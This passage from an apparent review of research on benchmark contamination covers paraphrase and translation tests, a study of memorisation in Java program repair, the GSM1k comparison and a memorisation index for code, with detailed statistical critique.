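Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination as a score that does not generalise, whatever the cause. They found inflation of about 9 points on GSM8K in three of the top models on a public leaderboard, and suggest that selection could have caused it. If thousands of people submit models and tune them to the benchmark, the highest scores will be partly due to luck and tuning, even if no test question was in the training data. A positive result from their test, ConStat, is therefore evidence that a score is inflated, but not that the model was trained on the test questions.

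### Leakage that survives rewriting

A model can also benefit from leakage without showing a drop. On GSM8K, Dekoninck and colleagues found that the paraphrase comparison missed exactly the contaminated models that had trained on paraphrases or for only one pass. They consider both situations more likely in practice than repeated training on the exact questions. *LogitTrace* (2025) uses the term "implicit contamination" for leakage whose effects persist after rephrasing, translation or restructuring.

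Sun and colleagues tested how well 20 rewriting methods remove the advantage a model gains from leakage. They chose ten models that had passed three contamination tests and fine-tuned each on the questions of five benchmarks separately. For mild contamination, they mixed the questions with 20,000 ordinary training examples and made one pass. For intensive contamination, they used the questions alone and made three passes. They compared the clean and contaminated models question by question on the original and rewritten benchmarks.

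The table gives some of their results for MMLU, averaged over the ten models. The second column shows how often rewriting alone changed whether a clean model was right. The last two columns show how often the contaminated model's result differed from the clean model's on the same version of a question.

| Change to the questions | Clean model's result changes | Clean and contaminated differ, mild | Clean and contaminated differ, intensive |
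|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| Synonyms | 6.5% | 11.2% | 14.1% |
| Shuffled options | 18.6% | 10.9% | 13.2% |
| Translation into Chinese | 23.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Six changes combined | 31.4% | 9.9% | 11.1% |
| New analytical question on the same topic | 33.4% | 3.0% | 3.6% |

Swapping synonyms or translating the questions left almost as large a difference between clean and contaminated models as making no change. Combining six changes reduced the difference somewhat, but also altered nearly a third of the clean models' results. None of the 16 methods that aim to preserve meaning did significantly better than leaving the questions unchanged on all five benchmarks. The four methods that generate new questions did better on both benchmarks where the researchers tried them, but the new questions may no longer test the same ability.

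Some of the remaining difference may come from fine-tuning itself, which can change a model's answers to questions it has never seen. The last row suggests that this effect is small, unless the new questions were so easy that both models usually got them right. The three tests used to select clean models can miss leaks, so some of the "clean" models may have seen MMLU before.

The fifth benchmark, RepliQA, avoids this second problem. Its questions concern invented people and places, and its makers published it too late for any of the models to have trained on it. Translation into Chinese worked well here. After mild contamination, clean and contaminated models differed on 29.1% of the original questions but only 3.4% of the translated ones. Perhaps the contaminated models had learned the invented facts only as English strings, whereas their earlier training had already covered MMLU's subjects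 to some extent.

Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, studied leakage in the opposite direction, from a translation to the original. They fine-tuned four models on English training data plus Arabic translations of none, 10%, 50% or all of the test questions, then tested the models in English. The table shows MMLU accuracy with none and with all of the Arabic questions, and the AUC of Min-K%++ on the English text when all were included.

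| Model | Accuracy, no Arabic questions | Accuracy, all Arabic questions | Min-K%++ AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 69.0% | 0.396 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 43.1% | 0.338 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 28.4% | 0.385 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% | 0.336 |

English accuracy rose with every increase in Arabic exposure for all four models, while Min-K%++ never did better than chance on MMLU. Leakage may not explain the whole rise, because the models that saw more Arabic questions also received more training. Gemma began below the 25% expected from guessing, so it may partly have learned how to answer in the required format. A control group trained on the same number of other Arabic questions would have separated these effects. On XQuAD, where the model finds the answer in a supplied passage, the results were mixed, and Mistral's score fell from 0.302 to 0.114 at full exposure.

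Abbas and colleagues also gave the models each MMLU question in English, Arabic and French, and measured how often all three answers agreed. Gemma's agreement rose from 27% with none of the Arabic questions leaked to 85% with all of them leaked. Stable answers in a transformation test count as evidence against leakage, but here leakage made answers more stable. Much of Gemma's agreement was probably on wrong answers, since its English accuracy was only 28%. Mistral gained the most in accuracy, but its agreement rose only from 24% to 31%. Agreement across languages is therefore poor evidence for or against leakage.

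### Edits that make a memorised answer wrong

A memorised answer stays correct when a question is reworded, so edits that change the correct answer expose this kind of leakage better. Park and colleagues developed such a test for vision-language models. In one example, the model answers a multiple-choice question about the speed limit on a road sign in a photograph. An image generator produces a similar scene with a different number on the sign, so that another option becomes correct. Human reviewers then remove any image whose question no longer has a clear answer.

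The clean LLaVA model scored 37.8% on the original MMStar and 69.3% on the edited version. The clean Qwen2-VL model rose from 62.0% to 78.2%. The edited questions were therefore easier for both models, so extra difficulty cannot explain any drop. All 12 contaminated versions of the two models still scored between 7.1 and 43.0 points lower on the edited questions than on the originals.

Edits that make questions easier can also hide a leak. If an edit raises a clean model's score by 30 points, a model with 10 points of inflation may still score higher on the edited version, and a check for a drop would miss the leak. The test worked on the contaminated LLaVA models partly because fine-tuning had damaged them. They scored only 33% to 44% on edited questions where the clean model scored 69.3%. A few copies of a benchmark in a large pre-training run may raise a model's score without doing this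 kind of damage.

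## A study of both signals in Java program repair

In a study published in April 2026, De Koning and colleagues measured both signals on the same Java bugs. They asked seven language models to repair the bugs, rewrote the faulty code without changing what it did, and asked again. For the four models with open weights, they also checked whether repair rates fell most on the code to which each model assigned the highest likelihood, which would suggest memorisation.

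The study grew out of the first author's master's thesis, *Metamorphic Testing for LLM-based Code Repair* (de Koning, 2025). The thesis used the same benchmarks, models and transformations but kept a different selection of bugs, so comparing the two analyses helps to show how robust the results are.

### How the experiment worked

The bugs came from two benchmarks. Defects4J contains 854 bugs from established Java projects. *GitBug-Java* (Silva, Saavedra and Monperrus, 2024) contains 199 bugs that developers fixed between January and October 2023. The experiment used only bugs whose fix lies within a single function. De Koning counts 520 of these in Defects4J and 52 in GitBug-Java.

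The researchers wrote a program called CodeCocoon to alter the faulty functions in nine ways.

| Transformation | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the function | `add(a, b)` | `sum(a, b)` |
| Rename a parameter | `element` | `value` |
| Rename a local variable | `total` | `result` |
| Turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop | `for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)` | `int i = 0; while (i < n)`, with `i++` inside the loop |
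| Reverse an `if` | `if (a) {doA();} else {doB();}` | `if (!a) {doB();} else {doA();}` |
| Nest an `else if` | `else if (b) {doB();}` | `else { if (b) {doB();} }` |
| Swap the sides of an equality | `a == b` | `b == a` |
| Swap the sides of a comparison | `a > b` | `b < a` |
| Expand an increment | `i++` | `i += 1` |

The researchers chose these transformations from a longer list because people in an earlier study had rated them as natural. CodeCocoon applied every transformation wherever it could, so each bug had one altered version, often with many changes. Some of the altered code still looks unusual, such as `null == resultBuffer` in place of `resultBuffer == null`. GPT-4o-mini, one of the models under test, supplied the new names.

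Each prompt contained the faulty function, its documentation comment, one test that it failed and the resulting error trace. It did not say which line was wrong, and it asked the model to find the root cause and then write a corrected function. When the transformation renamed functions and parameters, the researchers updated those names in the documentation and the test but changed nothing else there. A model could therefore still recognise a bug from its test and keep the advantage of having seen that bug before.

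Every model received ten separate prompts for the original version of each bug and ten for the altered version. The three closed models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) proposed five patches per prompt, while the four open models (Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and StarCoder2 7B) proposed one. A prompt counted as a success if at least one patch compiled and passed all the project's tests. The success rate is the share of the ten prompts that succeeded.

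The extra patches raise the closed models' success rates, so those rates are not comparable with the open models' rates. A patch can also pass the tests without being correct, but this problem affects both versions of a bug. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and developers have since released several newer generations.

### Repair rates before and after the changes

De Koning and colleagues averaged each model's results over the bugs it had solved at least once in its ten attempts at the original version. They call these bugs "solvable".

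| Benchmark | Model | Solvable bugs | Original | Altered | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 409 | 77.31% | 72.42% | −4.89 |
| Defects4J | GPT-4o | 349 | 65.93% | 61.92% | −4.01 |
| Defects4J | GPT-4o-mini | 279 | 57.17% | 51.36% | −5.81 |
| Defects4J | Gemma 2 27B | 201 | 44.38% | 36.07% | −8.31 |
| Defects4J | Llama 3.1 8B | 179 | 35.08% | 19.11% | −15.98 |
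| Defects4J | Mistral 7B | 110 | 25.64% | 18.73% | −6.91 |
| Defects4J | StarCoder2 7B | 36 | 13.89% | 6.11% | −7.78 |
| GitBug-Java | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 68.11% | 68.38% | +0.27 |
| GitBug-Java | GPT-4o | 17 | 50.59% | 52.35% | +1.76 |
| GitBug-Java | GPT-4o-mini | 15 | 55.33% | 46.67% | −8.67 |

All seven models did worse on the altered Defects4J bugs, and every drop was statistically significant. On GitBug-Java, two of the three closed models did slightly better after the changes. GPT-4o-mini did worse, but with only 15 bugs the difference was not significant (p = 0.074). The study does not report results for the open models on GitBug-Java.

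Results for some individual bugs changed far more than the averages. Claude repaired the Defects4J bug Jsoup-15 in all ten attempts at the original and in none at the altered version. Among hundreds of bugs, chance will produce some large changes in both directions, so in the thesis de Koning tested each bug separately. For the three closed models on Defects4J, 18 results were significantly worse on the altered version and 4 were significantly better. If altering the bugs had made no difference, the two numbers should have been about equal.

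Success rates dropped most for bugs that a model had solved at least 70% of the time. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because higher success rates have more room to drop.

De Koning and colleagues also tried to identify which transformations lowered the models' success. Nesting an `else if` was most consistently associated with lower success for both Claude and GPT-4o. Gemma's success was lower when variable names changed or the sides of an equality were swapped. But CodeCocoon had applied all possible changes at once, so the analysis compares functions that contain an `else if` with functions that do not. The researchers acknowledge that functions with an `else if` may simply be longer or more complicated.

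Their analysis also allowed for up to 129 effects per model, counting single transformations, pairs and triples. About six of these would pass a 5% significance threshold by chance, and the researchers list between none and six for each model. Claude's six results are harder to dismiss because all had p-values below 0.01. However, renaming had appeared to affect Claude most in a different statistical test in the thesis, so it is unclear which transformations matter.

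### One bug in detail

De Koning read all of Claude's answers for one Defects4J bug, Lang-43. The faulty function copies quoted text from a template. When it reaches an escaped quotation mark, it adds the mark to the output but does not move forward in the template, so it adds the same mark repeatedly until the program runs out of memory. The developers' fix adds one line, `next(pos);`, which moves the position forward.

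Claude passed the tests in seven of ten attempts at the original version and in none of ten at the altered version. It misdiagnosed the bug all 20 times, blaming a loop further down. But in six answers to the original, it also added the missing line or an equivalent in the right place, without explaining why. It changed that part of the function only once in the altered version, and the patch failed.

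De Koning takes this as a clear sign of memorisation. It is better evidence than a drop in performance alone, because extra difficulty does not explain why a model would add the correct line while attributing the bug to something else. However, a model's written explanation may be a poor guide to how it produced a patch. Claude could also have copied the pattern from a few lines below the bug, where the same function calls `next(pos);` just before returning. But the altered function contained the same pattern under a new name, and Claude did not use it to repair the bug.

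The Lang-43 case shows what a memorised fix might look like, but not how common such fixes are. The bug was one of ten in Defects4J on which Claude did significantly worse after the changes, and de Koning did not analyse the other nine in the same way.

### Drops in familiar and unfamiliar code

The joint analysis covers only the four open models, because the closed models' developers do not provide the token probabilities needed to compute NLL. De Koning and colleagues took NLL values for part of Defects4J from Ramos and colleagues and computed the rest with the same software. They then ranked the bugs by NLL for each model and divided them into five bands.

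In all four models, the average drop was largest in the band with the lowest NLL, which contains the most familiar code. Memorisation would produce this pattern. In Gemma, Mistral and StarCoder2, however, the drop grew again in the least familiar code. The researchers suggest that models are unstable on code they find hard to predict, so small changes can disrupt their answers there too.

They measured the relationship with a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and ranges from −1 to 1. They ranked the bugs by NLL and by the change in success rate, counting a drop as negative. A positive correlation therefore means that more familiar bugs tended to have larger drops in success rate. The calculation used only the lower half of the NLL range.

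| Model | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.303 | 0.0011 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.165 | 0.0472 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.218 | 0.0491 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 0.401 | 0.0798 |

The abstract describes the correlation as strong, but the main text classes these values as small or medium. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. That share is about 9% for Gemma and 3% for Llama. StarCoder2 has the highest correlation, but it solved so few bugs that the result was not significant.

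Using only the lower half of the range matters because the drops grew again at the upper end in three models. Those larger drops in unfamiliar code would weaken the correlation over the full range. In the thesis, de Koning argues that a model probably does not remember the fix when NLL is high, so familiarity should affect the drop only below some threshold. This is plausible but does not justify placing the threshold at the median.

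The significance of the weaker correlations is also uncertain. In the thesis, only Gemma's correlation, 0.307, was significant. The thesis included 228 bugs for Gemma, 177 for Llama, 144 for Mistral and 54 for StarCoder2, whereas the paper lists 201, 179, 110 and 36 as solvable. The paper's p-values are hard to reconcile with those numbers. If the correlations covered half of each model's solvable bugs, a standard two-sided test would give p-values of about 0.12 for Llama and 0.11 for Mistral. The researchers may have included more bugs or used a one-sided test. Gemma's result is significant under any of these assumptions.

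For Gemma, many of the most familiar bugs came from the Lang and Math projects. These projects and Codec combined low NLL with large drops. Projects in the older version of Defects4J also tended to have lower NLL and larger drops than those added later. Both patterns fit leakage, since people have had more time to copy the older code.

The projects also differ in the kind of code they contain. If Lang's functions are both predictable and sensitive to rewriting, its bugs will strengthen the correlation whether or not Gemma memorised their fixes. Bugs from one project are also not independent evidence. Comparing familiar and unfamiliar bugs within each project would be more informative.

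Two further explanations do not involve memorised fixes. The first is that code written in a conventional style has a low NLL, and rewriting it may remove more of the cues a model uses to process it. Conventional style could therefore cause both the low NLL and the larger drop. De Koning and colleagues consider this a limited problem because they computed NLL on the original code, which the transformations did not affect, but this does not rule out style as a shared cause. The second explanation is that models may repair familiar code more often in its original form, which leaves more room for their success rate to fall. Separating these effects would require a regression that adjusts for the original success rate and the properties of the code.

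A comparison of the four models gives little support for a link between familiarity and the size of the drop. Llama lost the most, almost 16 points, although Ramos and colleagues had found only limited signs of memorisation in the Llama 3.1 family. In their figures, the average NLL of the 8-billion-parameter Llama was only 0.11 lower on Defects4J than on GitBug-Java. Gemma's was 0.18 lower, but it lost only about half as many points as Llama. Llama may be more sensitive than Gemma to any rewriting.

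Exposure to a benchmark's code during training can help a model very little. StarCoder2 solved fewer bugs than any other model in the study, although its developers report training it on The Stack, which contains most of the repositories behind Defects4J.

### What the NLL values describe

The NLL values and the repairs came from different versions of the models. Ramos and colleagues measured NLL on base models, before any instruction tuning. De Koning and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions for the repairs because their prompts required a model to follow instructions. They do not report measuring NLL on those versions.

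Instruction tuning starts from the base model, so code that the base model memorized will often still be memorized afterward. But further training can weaken memorization, so a bug could have a low NLL in the base model even though the tuned version that attempted the repair no longer had the fix memorized. Anyone with enough computing power could check for this, because both versions of each model are publicly available.

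The NLL values also cover whole files, so they mostly reflect familiarity with the project rather than with the fix. The fix for Lang-43, for example, adds one line to a whole class of text-formatting code. Familiarity with the rest of that class might help a model repair the bug even if it had never seen the fix.

A narrower measurement would score only the corrected lines, given the code before them. The evaluator could compare that score with the score for another patch that also passes the tests. If the developers' version scored much higher than an equally good alternative, the model would be more likely to have seen the fix. This measurement would be noisier because it covers few tokens, but it would test more directly whether the fix leaked.

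Several bugs can affect the same file, which is a further complication. Ramos and colleagues removed files that overlapped by more than 85%, keeping the oldest version. If De Koning and colleagues used one file's NLL for several bugs, those bugs contributed less independent information than the same number of bugs in different files would have.

### Whether GitBug-Java is a clean control

GitBug-Java is meant to provide bugs that the models have not seen. De Koning and colleagues first say that its bugs date from after the models' training cutoffs, the dates when their training data end. In their results, however, they give cutoffs of October 2023 for the two OpenAI models and about November 2023 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would place nearly all of the bugs before the cutoffs.

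Anthropic's own pages put Claude's cutoff a year later than that. According to *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained on data up to November 2024. Anthropic's table of models gives the same month and describes the model's knowledge as most reliable up to October 2024. By then, every fix in GitBug-Java had been public for at least a year and the benchmark had been on GitHub since early 2024, so Claude could have trained on both the fixes and the benchmark.

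The paper's dates for the OpenAI models agree with the developer's. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* and *GPT-4o mini* both list a knowledge cutoff of 1 October 2023. Only bugs fixed in October 2023 fall after it. Silva and colleagues found at most 32 bugs in any one month, so at least 167 of the 199, or 84%, predate the cutoff. They chose 2023 because it was later than the training data of all notable models at the time, but a new benchmark can lose that advantage within a year or two.

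Many of the projects are also much older than the bugs. Of the 52 single-function bugs, 37 come from Traccar, whose repository dates from 2012 and had more than 8,000 commits (saved changes) by late 2023. Another six come from jsoup, which also supplies bugs to Defects4J. A model could have learned most of the code in both projects even if its training data ended before the fixes.

GitBug-Java is therefore better described as less exposed than as clean. Its fixes have had less time to spread than those in Defects4J, which people have copied and discussed for a decade. If repeated copies cause memorisation, the drop should be larger on Defects4J, as it was for Claude and GPT-4o. This difference could reflect leakage on both benchmarks, with a stronger effect on Defects4J.

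The small number of bugs makes even this contrast uncertain. With ten prompts per version and 17 bugs, random variation between answers alone gives GPT-4o's average difference a standard error of nearly 4 points. Its drop on Defects4J was about that large, so the GitBug-Java result cannot rule out a similar drop. The benchmarks also differ in more than exposure, since 71% of the single-function bugs in GitBug-Java come from one project, Traccar, and the result may depend on how its developers write code.

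### How choosing solved bugs can create a drop

The rule for choosing bugs also biases the averages on both benchmarks. A bug counted only if the model solved the original version at least once in ten attempts, but the altered version did not have to meet any such condition. This favours bugs on which the model was lucky with the original. On a second set of attempts, the success rate would fall on average even if the bugs were unchanged, an effect known as regression to the mean.

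Suppose a model has a true success rate of 5% on each of 1,000 bugs and makes ten attempts at each. It will succeed in about 500 of the 10,000 attempts. The chance of at least one success on a given bug is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40.1%, so the 500 successes will fall on about 401 bugs. If a researcher keeps only those bugs, the success rate on them will be 500 out of 4,010 attempts, or about 12.5%.

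If the model makes ten new attempts at the same 401 bugs, its success rate will be about 5%, because that was always its true rate. A researcher who had renamed a few variables before these new attempts would see a drop of 7.5 points and might attribute it to the new names.

For any true success rate p, the expected rate on the original versions of the selected bugs is

observed rate = p / (1 − (1 − p)¹⁰)

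The table shows how quickly the effect shrinks as p rises.

| True success rate | Chance of being selected | Expected original rate after selection | False drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 10.9% | 8.9 |
| 5% | 40% | 12.5% | 7.5 |
| 10% | 65% | 15.4% | 5.4 |
| 20% | 89% | 22.4% | 2.4 |
| 30% | 97% | 30.9% | 0.9 |
| 50% | over 99% | 50.0% | under 0.1 |

StarCoder2's results resemble the 5% row. Its success rate fell from 13.89% (50 of 360 attempts) to 6.11% (22 of 360). If its true rate were 6.11% on every bug and the transformations had no effect, selection would produce an original rate of about 13.1%, so selection alone could account for most of the drop. This calculation is an illustration, not a finding of De Koning and colleagues, and it assumes that all the bugs were equally hard for StarCoder2, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

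The small p-value does not rule this out. The researchers used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences between paired results tend to go in one direction. Selection makes the differences tend downwards, so the test can be highly significant even when the transformations have no effect.

De Koning's thesis gives some indication of how large the problem is. De Koning removed bugs on which a model always failed or always succeeded in both versions, which treats the two versions alike. This left 54 bugs for StarCoder2, compared with 36 in the paper. If both analyses used the same runs, StarCoder2 solved the 18 additional bugs only after CodeCocoon had altered them. Adding at least one success for each would raise its total on the altered versions from 22 to at least 40, against 50 on the originals. But the runs may have differed, since it is otherwise hard to explain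 why Llama's count is slightly lower in the thesis than in the paper.

For the closed models, the two sets of results match closely enough to estimate the effect of the selection rule. In the thesis, the average drops over 401 Defects4J bugs were 4.1 points for Claude, 2.5 for GPT-4o and 3.1 for GPT-4o-mini. These averages cover more bugs than two of the paper's averages, so the fairest comparison is the total number of successful prompts lost.

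| Model | Prompts lost, counting only bugs solved in the original | Prompts lost, treating both versions alike |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 200 | 164 |
| GPT-4o | 140 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 162 | 124 |

The paper's selection rule therefore made the closed models' loss on Defects4J look larger. Between about 18% and 28% of the loss disappears when both versions receive the same treatment, so selection explains only part of it. All three drops in the thesis were statistically significant.

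Selection cannot explain all of Llama's drop either. With ten attempts per bug, the false drop never exceeds 10 points, and it approaches that limit only as the true success rate approaches zero. Llama lost 15.98 points, and its average success rate on the originals was 35%, so its true success rate on most bugs was probably well above the range where selection has a large effect. Llama did get worse when the code changed, but that could reflect brittleness as easily as memorisation.

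The results on GitBug-Java partly address the selection problem. De Koning and colleagues used the same rule there, and the success rates of Claude and GPT-4o did not fall, so the rule alone evidently does not produce a large drop for every model. But selection has little effect on models that usually succeed, and these two solved their selected bugs at least half the time. Testing StarCoder2 or Mistral on GitBug-Java would be a stronger test, but the researchers reported no results for either model there.

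Selection may also distort the comparison between NLL bands. If models seldom repair unfamiliar code, a larger share of the bugs that pass the filter in the less familiar bands will have been repaired by luck, so repair rates there will fall further on a second attempt. This could contribute to the larger drops in the least familiar code, which the researchers attribute to unstable predictions.

Running the original versions again would fix this. The researchers could still select bugs using the first ten attempts, then make ten new attempts at the same originals and compare those with the attempts at the altered versions. In the example with a 5% success rate, both sets would succeed about 5% of the time, and the false drop would disappear. Only the selected bugs need the extra attempts, which would mean 360 more prompts for StarCoder2.

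## Joining the signals across models and within single answers

For each model, De Koning and colleagues ranked bugs by familiarity and checked whether performance dropped most on the familiar ones when the code changed. Other researchers have combined the two signals across models and within single answers. Across models, they check whether scores drop most on new questions for the models that predict a benchmark's text best. Within single answers, they change a task and check whether the model's answer still resembles the original solution.

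### A second GSM8K

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) made the larger-scale comparison with GSM1k, a commissioned set of 1,205 new problems that imitate GSM8K. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve and wrote a new one with that number of steps, without help from a language model. Other annotators then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded problems where the two answers differed. This check and a final audit cut 2,108 problems to 1,375. The new answers tended to be larger numbers than those in GSM8K, which can make a problem harder for a model, so the researchers removed another 170 problems to make the two sets more comparable.

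Nineteen people who had not written any of the problems tested how closely GSM1k matched GSM8K by trying to pick the one GSM1k problem out of groups of five. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, against 20% expected from guessing, a difference that could be due to chance. Fourteen other people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k was, if anything, slightly easier.

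A further check used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8K. They scored about the same on GSM8K and GSM1k, but this is weak evidence because they can hardly solve the problems. The largest GPT-2 solved 0.9% of GSM8K and 0.7% of GSM1k, so its score had almost no room to drop.

Braun proposes a stricter test, checking whether a blind classifier can tell the two sets apart, because people may miss a difference that affects a model. Braun argues that until someone rules out such differences, a lower score on GSM1k could reflect memorisation, imperfect matching or overfitting to the conventions of GSM8K, and that one cannot tell which from the models' answers.

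### How much the models lost

The table shows results for ten of the models. The last column shows results from repeating the test with worked examples from outside GSM8K and a slightly different answer format. Because of rounding, some drops differ by 0.1 from the gap between the scores beside them.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points | Drop with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
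| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3 Mini 4K | 78.8% | 74.8% | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.1% | 36.4% | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2% | 84.6% | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 76.7% | 74.8% | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B RL | 18.7% | 21.7% | −3.1 | 6.4 |

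With the standard prompt, 17 of the 63 models had a drop that was significant at the 5% level, many more than chance would produce. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets.

The size of a drop depended heavily on the prompt. In the most extreme case, DeepSeekMath's GSM8K score rose from 18.7% to 76.0% with the other prompt, probably because the marking program had rejected the format of its earlier answers, and its gain became a drop of 6.4 points. Zhang and colleagues found that even the choice of worked examples changed the results considerably, although the same model families still showed drops.

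Other ways of writing fresh questions give different figures for the same models. Dekoninck and colleagues, who used questions written by GPT-4 Turbo, estimated that Mistral 7B's GSM8K score was inflated by 8.3 points, three times its drop on GSM1k. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that changed only the numbers in GSM8K problems and counted logical errors separately from arithmetic errors. Mistral 7B made logical errors about 4 percentage points more often on the changed problems, but Phi-3 Mini 4K made them 2 points less often. Phi-3 may have learned GSM8K's methods well enough to cope with new numbers but not with new problems. However, its drop on GSM1k almost vanished with the other prompt, so there may be little discrepancy between the two tests to explain.

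Zhang and colleagues suggest that the leading models' scores did not drop either because their developers filtered the training data more carefully or because the models reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones. They favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and its developer is unlikely to have protected only its largest model from leakage. If they are right, the absence of a drop is weak evidence of whether the old problems were in a model's training data.

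GSM8K has since lost most of its value for this kind of comparison. When people rather than a program marked the answers, two models from 2024 scored almost the same on GSM8K and GSM1k: Claude 3 Opus got 95.5% and 95.2%, and GPT-4 Turbo got 95.2% and 95.1%. A model that already solves almost every problem has little to gain from memorising them. Many of the remaining errors may come from faults in the benchmark, since *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) attributes most errors on most of the older benchmarks it examines to wrong labels or bad questions.

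Developers have also moved on to harder tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no published scores even on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, though developers can have other reasons for leaving a benchmark out. *GIM* (2026) cites a survey of 60 benchmarks, which found that nearly half no longer separated the best models and that keeping the test questions private had not prevented this. Newer models may also have trained on GSM1k itself, since its makers promised to publish it by June 2025 at the latest.

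### Two versions of one correlation

Zhang and colleagues measured familiarity by computing each model's log-likelihood per character on the GSM8K test examples. Unlike with NLL, a higher value means the text is more familiar. Models with higher values tended to have larger drops, and each additional point of drop was associated with a 0.012 increase in log-likelihood per character.

The paper is inconsistent about the strength of this relationship. The abstract gives a Spearman r² of 0.36, while the main text gives a Spearman rank correlation of 0.36, with a p-value of 0.03. Familiarity accounts for 36% of the variation in the ranking of the drops if 0.36 is the squared value, which would make the correlation 0.60, but only 13% if 0.36 is the correlation itself.

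The p-value of 0.03 is more consistent with a correlation of 0.36 than with one of 0.60. A correlation of 0.36 would need about 36 models to give that p-value, while a correlation of 0.60 would need only 13. The full results cover 47 models with open weights, so a sample of 36 is much more plausible. With 36 models, a correlation of 0.60 would have had a p-value of about 0.0001.

Zhang and colleagues also report Kendall's τ, another measure of agreement between rankings, as 0.29. For roughly normal data, this corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.42, which is closer to 0.36 than to 0.60. Their Pearson r² of 0.26 implies a correlation of 0.51, which is closer to 0.60. But a few extreme models can raise Pearson's measure because it uses the values rather than their ranks, and the paper may have mislabelled this figure too. The Spearman correlation was therefore most likely 0.36,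 within the range that De Koning and colleagues found between bugs.

Even the p-value of 0.03 may overstate the evidence, because it treats the models as independent. Eleven of the 47 open models are versions of Code Llama, which share much of their training. If one decision by a developer made all eleven familiar with GSM8K, the test would count that decision eleven times.

A third factor could also produce the correlation. Training a model on large amounts of school mathematics makes GSM8K more predictable to it. The same training may suit the model to GSM8K's style more than to GSM1k's, in which case both the likelihood and the drop would rise without any leaked test question. To check this, one could subtract the model's log-likelihood on GSM1k from its log-likelihood on GSM8K, which would remove its general skill at predicting such problems and leave its extra familiarity with the published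 ones. Zhang and colleagues used only the likelihood of GSM8K.

### Models that break the pattern

Zhang and colleagues identify several models that do not fit the trend. Llemma, an open model for mathematics, assigned GSM8K a high likelihood but showed almost no drop in score. Its developers published the training data and reported very few GSM8K examples in it. This looks like membership without score inflation, though Llemma's training on other mathematics could equally explain the high likelihood.

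Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, 7.2 points, but a fairly low likelihood. Its developers trained it with a reward model, a second model that scored each step of its solutions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reward model passed on information about correct chains of reasoning for GSM8K, even if the problems were never in the training data. A likelihood test could miss this kind of leakage, because teaching a model which steps to take need not make the published wording more probable.

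The two versions of Mixtral 8x22B are harder to explain. The base version had the lowest likelihood of any model on GSM8K and the instruction-tuned version had the highest, yet their drops were similar, at 2.0 and 2.6 points respectively. The base version's low likelihood is also odd for such a large model, since larger models usually predict text better. A measurement error is possible.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that leakage is probably only part of the reason for the drops. Developers may collect training data that resemble a benchmark, or save many versions of a model during training and release the one that scores best on it. Either practice can raise a model's score on GSM8K more than on GSM1k, even if the model never saw a GSM8K test question.

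A correlation across models also cannot show that the familiar questions are the ones that inflate a score. Suppose a model has memorised 100 questions that it could have solved anyway, and its developer has tuned it to a style of problem that makes up another 100. The model will assign the test a high likelihood, and its score will drop sharply when the questions are transformed, but the two effects come from different questions. To connect them, a researcher has to look at individual questions or answers.

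### Changing what a program should do

In *Memorize or Generalize?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for both signals in the code a model writes. They start with a programming task that has a published solution and ask GPT-5 to change one piece of its logic. GPT-5 then edits the description to match, keeping as much of the wording as it can. In one example, the original task is to find the k largest numbers in a list, and the changed task is to find the k smallest. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model, solved the original but failed the changed version.

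The Harmful Memorization Index (HMI) multiplies two quantities:

HMI = average similarity to the original solution × relative accuracy drop

relative accuracy drop = 1 − (accuracy on changed tasks / accuracy on original tasks), or 0 if accuracy did not fall

The similarity score measures how close the model's answers to the changed tasks are to the solutions of the original tasks. It gives equal weight to the structure of the code and the number of edits between the two texts. The index multiplies this score by the drop in accuracy, so it is high only if accuracy falls and the answers stay close to the original solutions.

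Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, solved 30.8% of the original tasks in BigCodeBench, a benchmark of 1,140 Python tasks that rely on software libraries, and about 17.1% of the changed ones. Its relative drop was therefore 1 − 17.1/30.8, or 0.444. Its average similarity was 0.213, so its HMI was 0.213 × 0.444 = 0.095.

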